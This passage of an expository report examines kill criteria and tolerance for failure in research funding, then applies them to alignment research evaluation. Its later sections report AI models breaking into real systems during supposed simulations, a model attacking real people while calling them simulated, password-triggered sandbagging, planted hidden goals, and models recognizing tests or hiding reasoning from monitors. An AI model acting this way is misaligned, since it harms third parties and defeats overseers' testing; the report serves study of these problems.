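X has since moved toward having outside investors fund its projects. Taara became an independent company in March 2025, with Alphabet keeping a minority stake, and a separate venture fund, Series X Capital, invests in companies that leave X. A project must now eventually convince investors who did not start it, or lose its funding. This is a stricter test than offering teams applause and a bonus for stopping, but it will tend to favor projects that can show a profit within the life of a venture fund.

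Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, set up Google's Advanced Technology and Projects group (ATAP) with a limit of about two years per project, after which the work was supposed to move elsewhere or end. The limit should have made bonuses for stopping unnecessary, but in practice it could be extended. Project Ara, a phone with interchangeable parts, was public by October 2013, and Google canceled it almost three years later, in September 2016.

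No controlled study seems to have compared a laboratory that rewards stopping projects with one that does not. Most of what outsiders know about X's abandoned projects comes from X itself, which has little reason to publicize projects it was wrong to abandon.

### Paying for false kills

A bonus for stopping can make a team stop too soon. Suppose an engineer will earn $100,000 if a project succeeds, nothing if it fails, and $10,000 for ending it now. On average, the engineer gains by ending it whenever the chance of success is below 10%. If finishing costs the company $10 million and success is worth $60 million, the company should stop when the chance is below about 17%, so even with the bonus the team will continue projects with a chance between 10% and 17% that it should end. But if success is worth $400 million, the company should stop only when the chance is below 2.5%. The engineer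 then gains by ending a project with a chance between 2.5% and 10%, although the company would make more on average by finishing it. This danger is greatest for projects with enormous payoffs, which are the kind X looks for.

Managers' memories of past decisions may have a similar effect. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with 302 innovation managers in total. Having persisted with a failure made some managers expect to regret doing so again, and they were readier to stop the next failing project. Having dropped a project that later proved promising made others hold on longer. Both effects depended on personality. The first appeared only in managers who worried less about duty and loss, and the second only in those keenest on gains. Outside an experiment, managers have the second kind of experience less often,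 because they usually don't find out that a project they stopped would have succeeded.

A company could instead pay the team for running the decisive test, whatever the result. Chorus came close to this by valuing an experiment for how far it moved the odds of launch, up or down. Paying for the test would leave the team with no financial reason to prefer either result. The team could still choose an easy test or a hopeless one, so someone else should agree to the test before it starts.

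## Tolerance for failure and long review periods

Researchers may avoid a risky approach if they could lose their jobs over a bad result. The sixth premise of the argument for stopping early is that the prospect of being stopped does not make the work worse. Sethi and Iqbal's survey of Stage-Gate projects cast doubt on this premise, but only for products that reached the market. Economists have since examined the question with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and comparisons of real funders.

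### Manso's two-period model

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models an employer who wants a worker to try something new but can see only the results. In each of two periods, the worker can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk, and the period ends in success or failure. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success makes it look better than the known method.

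Manso defines exploitation as the worker using the known method in both periods. Exploration means the worker tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the known method if it fails.

Suppose the known method succeeds 40% of the time. The new one has a 30% chance in the first period and, if it succeeds, an 80% chance in the second. Exploitation, which uses the known method in both periods, produces 0.8 successes on average. Exploration, which tries the new method first, produces 0.3 in the first period. In the second, it produces 0.24 from continuing with the new method if it succeeded (30% × 80%) and 0.28 from returning to the known one if it failed (70% × 40%), for a total of 0.82 over both periods. The employer should therefore want exploration, although it produces fewer successes on average in the first period.

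The worker's choice depends on the pay. This table gives the worker's average earnings, ignoring differences in effort.

| Pay | Exploitation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per success | $8,000 | $8,200 |
| The same, with dismissal after a first-period failure | $5,600 | $5,400 |
| The same, with dismissal and $4,000 severance | $8,000 | $8,200 |
| $20,000 for a success in the second period only | $8,000 | $10,400 |

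The threat of dismissal reverses the worker's choice because a worker who explores fails in the first period 70% of the time, compared with 60% for one who exploits. Severance pay removes the difference, and paying only for late success makes exploration much more attractive.

Manso derives the cheapest contract that makes exploration the worker's best choice. It pays for success in the second period but not in the first, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract pays nothing for a first-period success partly because the known method is more likely to produce one. Waiting also gives the employer a second result from which to infer what the worker did in the first period.

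Sometimes the contract also pays for early failure, depending on whether early failure or two successes is better evidence that the worker explored. In the example, an explorer is 1.17 times as likely as an exploiter to fail at first (70% against 60%) but 1.5 times as likely to succeed twice (24% against 16%), so the employer should reward two successes. If the known method worked 70% of the time, and the new one 60% at first and 90% after a success, the ratios would be 1.33 for early failure and 1.10 for two successes. Early failure would then be the better evidence, and paying for it could be the cheapest way to keep the worker from falling back on the known method. The employer would still have to reward two successes, because otherwise the worker could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

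An employer who sets pay one period at a time can't make these promises. If the new method is demanding enough, no series of one-period contracts will get the worker to explore it. This is the model's argument for long review periods. But the worker must learn the first result promptly to know whether to go back to the known method. A funder can therefore discuss results every few months but decide about funding only every five years.

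### When dismissal still makes sense

Manso's conclusion about dismissal depends on what the worker is tempted to do instead. If the main temptation is to shirk, the threat of dismissal lets the employer pay less to motivate effort, and the employer should dismiss people somewhat more readily than the value of the remaining work would justify. If the main temptation is to fall back on the known method, the employer should dismiss people less readily than that value would justify, and sometimes keep a worker whose second period will cost more than it earns. An employer who wants only the known method done well should use the threat freely.

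In this model, a worker who explores drops the new method after one failure. The model therefore supports tolerating people whose projects fail, and it is compatible with ending those projects quickly. A large company can do both by moving the team to other work, and Chorus made this easier by having its staff work on several molecules at once. A startup with one product can't, because ending the project usually ends the jobs too.

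### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas on 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the "previous manager" described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there were likely to lose money at first.

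Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people playing a game to different pay schemes. Two of the schemes included a threat that the game would end halfway if total profit was below 800 francs, the game's currency.

| Pay | Chose a new location, periods 1–10 | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
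| The same, with a threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with the threat and a 250-franc payment if terminated | 59% | 65% |

The first column gives the average share of periods people spent away from the business district. People threatened with termination explored about as little as those who earned a share of profits from the start. Those who scored as more risk-averse on a separate test were especially likely to stay with the old strategy.

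The fixed wage did better than ordinary profit sharing, but people on it spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records. Failure didn't lower their pay, but they had little financial reason to search carefully. Average profit was also highest with pay for late results, at 111 francs a period, compared with 102 with the fixed wage and 96 with ordinary profit sharing.

The evidence for the payment on termination is weaker than the last column suggests. Those figures leave out people whose game ended early, who made up 18% of the group with the threat alone and 27% of the group with the payment. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after the first ten periods, the harm from the threat remained clear, but the benefit of the payment was not statistically significant. The payment did increase exploration in the first half, but that result was only just statistically significant.

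People could also reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, and Ederer and Manso acknowledge that the predicted harm depends crucially on this. If a team can meet a kill criterion with the old method, it has a reason to use that method. A team could not meet ARPA-E's cost target for grid storage by repeating what others had done. A target like that should discourage exploration less, although the experiment did not test one.

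The experiment lasted about an hour and was designed so that exploring was the right choice. It shows that a threat of termination can make people too cautious, but not how often this happens in research, where many new ideas are worse than the old ones.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence from real research. It studies biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that funds people rather than projects. The institute appoints its investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction freely. Those who fail a review get about two more years of support while they look for other funding.

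The comparison group were scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and supports a project with aims fixed in advance. Failure also hurts the chances of renewal much more than it does for the other group.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to the winners who most resembled the institute's choices. They compared changes in each group's output over time, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

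By this comparison, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by about 40% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The investigators also moved into topics that were new to them, and they published about a third more papers that were cited less than their least cited earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks. But the number of flops grew roughly in line with the total number of papers, so the average paper was no more likely to flop than before. Stronger evidence of risk-taking comes from the change in topics and from the number of highly cited papers, which grew much faster than the total.

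The study can't show how much of this was due to tolerance. Howard Hughes investigators also had generous funding, more freedom, prestige and detailed feedback, any of which could have helped. The institute may also have picked scientists who were about to do their best work, and matching on past records would not fully correct for that. Citations measure only influence on other scientists. All the scientists studied were exceptional, so a long appointment might do less for an average researcher or encourage some to shirk.

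The institute does stop funding people. Its practice is close to Manso's contract. It waits a long time before deciding, rewards lasting success and gives some protection to those who fail.

### Venture investors who wait longer

In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) looked for the same effect among startups that had gone public. They measured an investor's tolerance by how long it had kept funding earlier failing companies before writing them off. Startups with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, judged by their patents and the influence of those patents. Tolerance mattered most for companies at high risk of failure.

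According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the link between an investor's tolerance for failure and a startup's innovation was much stronger when the investor had come in early. The link lasted for years after the startup went public, when most venture investors had sold their shares. Tian and Wang think early investors shape a company's culture. They also report that the result does not simply reflect tolerant investors being matched with more innovative startups.

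The measure counts money spent on companies that failed, so some of what it records as tolerance must be false continuation. An investor who is slow to notice failure would also look tolerant. The sample contains only startups that went public, so it shows a benefit among the successes but not what the investors lost by waiting longer on the failures. More patents also don't necessarily mean higher returns.

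### The price of a promise not to stop

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that tolerance for failure can reduce radical innovation, even if it encourages founders to take risks. A funder who promises not to stop funding a project gives up the option to abandon it. Because that option is most valuable for projects that are unlikely to succeed, the funder will choose safer ones.

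Comparing the earlier project, which has a 15% chance of earning $60 million, with a safer one illustrates the problem. The safer project also costs $1 million and then $10 million and has the same imperfect test after the first stage, but it has an 80% chance of earning $15 million.

| Expected profit ($ million) | Funder must finish | Funder may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | −2.0 | 3.3 |
| Safer project | 1.0 | 1.8 |

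A funder who has to see a project through will accept only the safer project, while one who can stop partway will prefer the long shot. In venture capital, founders give the investor a larger share of the company in exchange for tolerance of failure. To break even on the safer project, an investor needs about 81% of the proceeds with the right to stop and 92% without it. An investor without that right would lose money on the long shot even with 100% of the proceeds.

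In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, investors who compete for founders may all promise to tolerate failure, leaving no money for the most radical projects. This is more likely where failure carries a heavy stigma, because founders there care more about not being shut down. The pattern could also sustain itself, since failure may stay shameful if few investors close companies. Funders who do not need a profit can avoid the problem, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing as examples.

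Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument is compatible with Manso's. Manso asks how to get a worker to explore once the employer has decided to pay for exploration, while they ask which projects a funder will start if it applies one policy to all of them. Tian and Wang's sample cannot settle the second question because it leaves out startups that tolerant investors refused to fund. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite two 2013 papers as initial support for the idea that tolerance encourages risk within funded projects but discourages funders from starting risky ones.

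They apply the same reasoning to people, suggesting that a company's board will hire an untested chief executive only if it can easily fire them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute seems to fit this pattern, since it gives its long appointments to scientists with outstanding records. A funder that offered the same terms to unknown researchers would take a much larger risk.

### Tolerant toward managers, strict with teams

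The ARPA agencies may offer a way to combine tolerance for failure with milestones. Pierre Azoulay, who also worked on the Howard Hughes study, and his colleagues describe a model in which the tolerance for failure applies to the program managers, who do the exploring, while the performers work to milestones.

This division makes sense in Manso's terms. A program manager can back six unlikely methods without being dismissed when five fail, and the agency keeps the right to stop each one. A performer is less able to fall back on a known method if the program's target rules it out. Many performers are university groups or companies with other sources of income, so losing an award need not put anyone out of work.

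The arrangement fits the model less well in rewarding late success, because program managers usually leave before anyone knows whether their technology mattered. Their reward has to come through reputation, and several from DARPA went on to senior posts in universities, government and industry. But future employers may judge them by how exciting their programs looked at the time.

The evidence for the arrangement is mostly indirect. ARPA-E's program directors chose many projects that reviewers disagreed about, as one would expect if they felt free to take risks. The National Academies found a culture in which staff could criticize one another's ideas without fear of reprisal. That finding relies heavily on interviews with people who had worked at or with the agency, and the project data cover only its first six years. ARPA-E was also fairly lenient with the teams it funded. It let most projects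 that missed a go/no-go milestone continue, so its record can't show how strict enforcement affects those teams.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the features of the ARPA model work better together than separately, but they note that nobody has explored how such features interact in research programs. An agency could test part of this idea by randomly splitting the teams in a program into two halves before they plan their work. It would tell one half that their funding is safe for three years and the other half that they face a go/no-go milestone after one year. Independent experts could rate the novelty of each team's plan without knowing its funding terms, and an outside laboratory could measure the results at the end.

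## What interim results can show in alignment research

When an energy program ends, an outside laboratory can test the team's battery and determine whether the team succeeded. Alignment research has no such final test, because it aims for safe behavior in AI systems more capable than any that researchers can test today. This makes it hard to check the third premise of the argument for stopping early, that interim evidence predicts final value.

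### Why the final outcome is hard to observe

Alignment researchers can seldom check how well their early tests predicted the final result. A drug company can, because it eventually learns whether regulators approved its drug or whether patients lived longer, though this may take ten years.

One obstacle is that the system that matters may not exist yet, and a method that works on this year's model could fail on the next. The AI company Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its safety assessment is limited partly because capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

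Serious failures may also be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

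Testing for rare failures takes a very large number of trials. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without failing, researchers can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 tasks of that kind. If people give it a million such tasks a day, it could still fail on about 300 of them.

When an alignment method works, there is no event to count. After a year without a serious incident, nobody knows whether the method prevented one, whether the model would have behaved well anyway, or whether a failure went unnoticed. Developers also use several methods at once, so they could hardly credit a good year to any one of them.

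Researchers therefore have to rely on interim measures without being able to calculate how well they predict later outcomes. They can set numerical targets for these measures, but Azoulay and colleagues' condition for the ARPA model also requires the mission itself to have quantifiable goals.

### A practical task against a simple baseline

The most direct interim measure is whether a method does a useful task better than a simple alternative. For example, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has produced methods for "steering" a model by changing its internal activity. The simple alternative to steering is writing better instructions in the prompt.

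*RealControlBench* (2026) compares the two on several tasks, including one in which models classify records of task attempts as safe or unsafe. Without help, the open model Qwen3-8B classified 37.2% of the records correctly. A prompt raised this to 46.9%, and the best steering method reached 48.3%. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the prompt reached 48.9% and the best steering method 51.1%. The percentages imply 288 records for Qwen and 133 for Gemma, so the best steering method beat the prompt by four records on Qwen and three on Gemma.

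These results look worse against an even cruder baseline, which is to call every record safe. Only about 14% of Gemma's records were actually unsafe, so this rule would have been right about 86% of the time. It would also have missed every unsafe record, which shows that accuracy was a poor measure for this task.

A result like this could justify ending work on a steering method for that task, but not ending interpretability research, which has other uses. A prompt works only if the model follows it, so a steering method that performs worse than a prompt on a cooperative model might still be the better choice for a model that is hiding something. A funder who wants the method for that purpose should test it on such a model.

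Researchers often omit the comparison. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives, and cites a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

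Whether a project passes a milestone also depends on the task chosen. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), researchers could read the right answer from a model's internal activity almost perfectly, but the methods they tried could not reliably correct the model's errors. The project would have passed a milestone for reading accuracy but been stopped at one for correcting errors.

### Recovering a planted flaw

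To test whether a method finds hidden flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth is often unknown for flaws that arise naturally. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model on purpose and check whether the method finds it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secretly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which automatically generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that steered models toward honesty lowered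 it to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which learned its behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding that interpretability results on models with planted flaws depend "strongly and unpredictably" on the training recipe.

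A method that can't find the easy flaws is a good candidate for stopping. If it fails only on the hardest models, that is a weak reason to stop, because it has done no worse than its competitors.

A useful method must also avoid reporting flaws in sound models. This test could not measure that, because all 56 models had a flaw, and the agent was not penalized for its nine or more wrong guesses. The gap matters because models can invent flaws. In its instructions for an AI auditor, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warns that a model with no planted behavior will still make up a "goal" if its prompt tells it to claim one.

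### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind auditing exercise, investigators don't know which models have a flaw and which don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes one run at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

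One team trained five models. Two of them, the sandbaggers, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead an investigator. A second team had to find the sandbaggers. The rules, fixed in advance, required this team to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, to be no more than 50% confident that any of the other models was, and to give clear evidence for every accusation.

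After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three models that weren't sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and finished with two correct, the same score they would have had by accusing every model.

This result could justify ending a plan to rely on these procedures before a release, since they have to work for a real team with limited time. It is much weaker evidence against any one technique, because coin tosses on five models would get two or fewer right half the time, and a different team might have used the same tools better. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly identified one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the investigators had trouble knowing when to trust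 them.

The exercise also suggested a change of direction, from identifying sandbagging models to restoring their performance. Training on a single correct answer fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which makes it unreliable for identifying sandbaggers, but a developer who wants to know what a model can do could use it on every model without knowing which ones are sandbagging.

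### Behavior tests

A behavior test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. If the test is sound, a bad score can justify ending work on a training method meant to prevent the misbehavior.

*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, shows how a test can raise false alarms. The researchers trained models on harmless data about unusual preferences, asked them open-ended questions and had another model score the answers. The standard test classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after one kind of training and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the other. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. The studies are not directly comparable, but a 5% rate on this test doesn't prove that harmful data caused the problem. A kill criterion should compare the trained model with an otherwise identical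 one trained on harmless data.

Misbehavior with real consequences is harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model's justifications for calling them simulated were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's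 reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

### When models recognize a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also states that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

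Researchers usually check whether a model recognizes a test by reading what it writes before it answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this measure a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without writing so and because developers often release only part of the text. The undercount could grow, since AISI found, according to 凤凰网, that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Asking a model afterward whether it was in a test doesn't solve the problem, because its reply doesn't show what it had recognized while answering the original prompt (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026)).

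If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, recognition does no harm to the test. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which voiced recognition had limited effect on behavior, and another in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be observed. But Anthropic found that suppressing voiced recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave more in some tests.

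Anthropic also used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity. With them, it linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

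The size of the effect matters. For example, suppose two training methods produce models A and B, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test.

| Model | Misbehaves in real use | Recognizes tests | Misbehaves in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 1.0% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 3.2% |

The test ranks A as safer than B, although A misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use. If both models recognized 90% of tests, the scores would be 1.0% and 0.4%, and the test would rank them correctly. Predictive validity falls when models differ in how often they recognize tests, or in how much they change their behavior when they do.

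Recognition could also cause a false kill. Suppose a new method reduces A's misbehavior in real use from 10% to 6% and also makes A behave the same way in tests. Its rate of misbehavior in tests would rise from 1% to 6%. A rule to drop any method that raises the test rate would then end a project that had made the model safer.

Sometimes a test gives no usable result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's outputs so often noted that it was being tested. A funder should plan for this outcome, because a team could otherwise present an inconclusive test as a pass.

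### A one-sided criterion for detecting hidden goals

Suppose a team is developing a method to detect hidden goals in AI models. Nobody can yet check it against goals that arose naturally, but a funder can still write a kill criterion for the first stage:

"By the end of month nine, the team must apply its method to 40 models from an outside laboratory. Twenty have a planted goal, and the other 20 had similar training on harmless data. The team will not know which are which. Funding for the method ends if it identifies the planted goal in fewer than ten of the first group or reports a hidden goal in more than five of the second. Otherwise, the team may begin stage 2."

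A method that finds 70% of such goals and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would fail by chance about 3% of the time. One that finds 35%, roughly what ordinary chat achieved in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, would reach ten out of 20 about 12% of the time. A method that flags every model would always fail.

Passing the test qualifies a method only for the next stage, because a planted goal may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a narrow behavior into a model changes a small, readable part of it, while a natural flaw might be more diffuse. Suppose that 10 of 100 methods would find natural goals, and that nearly all of those 10 pass, along with 30 of the other 90. A method that passes then has about a 24% chance of being useful, up from 10%, while one that fails has about a 0.5% chance. As with drug biomarkers, failing is stronger evidence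 than passing, provided that useful methods rarely fail the test.

The condition will not always hold, because a method that looks for suspicious plans in a model's written reasoning could work on natural goals and still fail on planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model directly trained to misbehave may do so without writing down any plan.

The laboratory can reduce this risk by planting goals that affect the kind of evidence the method uses. It should also confirm that each flawed model acts on its goal and that at least one other technique can find that goal. Stage 1 should use the easier types of model. Stage 2 should introduce harder types, different base models and a second blind team. Stage 3 could use flaws that nobody planted, such as those exposed by real incidents.

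The team should practice on a separate set of models. Someone outside the team should set the thresholds, because executives who wrote their own stopping rules remained biased toward continuing. A failure ends funding for this method but not for other work on detecting hidden goals.

### Cheaper tests that expire sooner

AI agents can already do part of the work of such a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure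 improvement in the agents alone.

The savings will be uneven. OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. If people still have to do half the work on a test, automating the rest can at most halve the labor cost. The agents also cost money. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September.

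Automation lets researchers repeat an audit many times. The exercise at AISI took 240 person-hours for five models, and the investigators could not repeat it once they knew the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in all, and each run could start without the answer.

Cheaper first tests would make more long shots worth trying, as they did for the startups that Ewens and colleagues studied. But testing more candidates adds little when the test has low predictive validity. If researchers use agents to try thousands of variants against the same planted flaws, the winner may just be the one best suited to those flaws, so the laboratory would need to keep making new flaws.

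Faster progress also makes results go out of date sooner. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties monitoring depends on have weakened since May, some faster than AISI expected. A detection method that passed in the spring may not work on a model released in the fall. The team should therefore have to repeat the test before using the method on a substantially different model.

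Failures can go out of date too. Some tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' study turned up useful evidence that the investigating agent, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), ignored or misread. The researchers expect that this gap may narrow as agents improve, so a tool that failed in early 2026 might pass with a better investigator. If the laboratory records why each method failed and keeps the methods working, it can rerun the rejected ones at little cost when stronger agents become available. Drug companies have no comparably cheap way to look for drugs they dropped by mistake.

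## Decisions to stop or redirect alignment programs

Several organizations have had to decide, on imperfect interim evidence, whether to continue research on making AI safe. Four programs have enough of a public record to compare: those of Google DeepMind, the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the UK research agency ARIA, and OpenAI. Four cases can't show whether stopping early makes such research more productive. Most of the evidence also comes from the organizations themselves, and nobody knows what the work they dropped would have achieved.

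### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a word, its activity at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network. It represents the list as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a much larger dictionary, then approximately rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can recognize, such as a question mark.

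In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. In an earlier progress update, the team had listed its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and studying how it works. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who did the work behind the decision, explain that nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to check the latents against. They therefore looked for a practical task, reasoning that if the method was ever going to serve ambitious purposes, it should already let researchers do something they could not easily do without it.

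They chose to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safety training). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words of a dangerous text.

The simple baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results. Smith and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new examples.

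A detector using the single best latent could not fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but it was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity. This probe lost only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data but 0.048 on the new examples, so the autoencoder apparently discarded information the detector needed.

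The team had expected the detector built on autoencoders to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should have less room to pick up accidental patterns. The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to find a flaw in the data, and fixing it probably helped the linear probe too. One latent that responded to question marks separated the two classes well, which led the researchers to realize that only their harmless examples contained questions.

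Smith and colleagues call the results disheartening but say they would not have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had found similar results on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes, including detecting flaws in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled by promising early results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the five researchers on that paper, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

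The team had a hypothesis and a baseline, but it published no pass mark or deadline that would have committed it to stopping. It made the decision itself, after investing heavily in the method. In Cooper's terms, the decision was closer to a hold than a kill. The team kept the autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behavior, and said it might return to working on them if someone made progress on their main flaws. Its researchers planned to move to other questions, such as how the internals of models trained to deceive differ from those of ordinary models.

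### Objections to the decision

The team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful requests because it expected them to have an advantage there. The objection that this task favored linear probes has some force, since probes need labeled examples of whatever they are meant to find. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, which matters because alignment researchers often don't know what they are looking for.

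*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested more directly whether sparse autoencoders discover the features in their data. It used artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may not resemble the activity of a real model, but it let the researchers check the results against a list of the true features, which the DeepMind team could not do.

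By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had turned its experience into a general policy, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems that matter for safety, using practical tasks to measure progress. Under this policy, researchers should set a time limit on open-ended exploration and then test the result on such a task. They should try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those fail. The time limit works like a fixed review date, although the researchers still choose the task they will be judged on.

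Critics think that requiring interpretability methods to beat baselines that ignore a model's internals will favor the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that these methods carry extra overhead, so the research that continues will be whatever beat the baselines, whether or not it produced understanding. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. That is true, but two successes don't show how many equally open-ended inquiries led nowhere.

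### TrojAI

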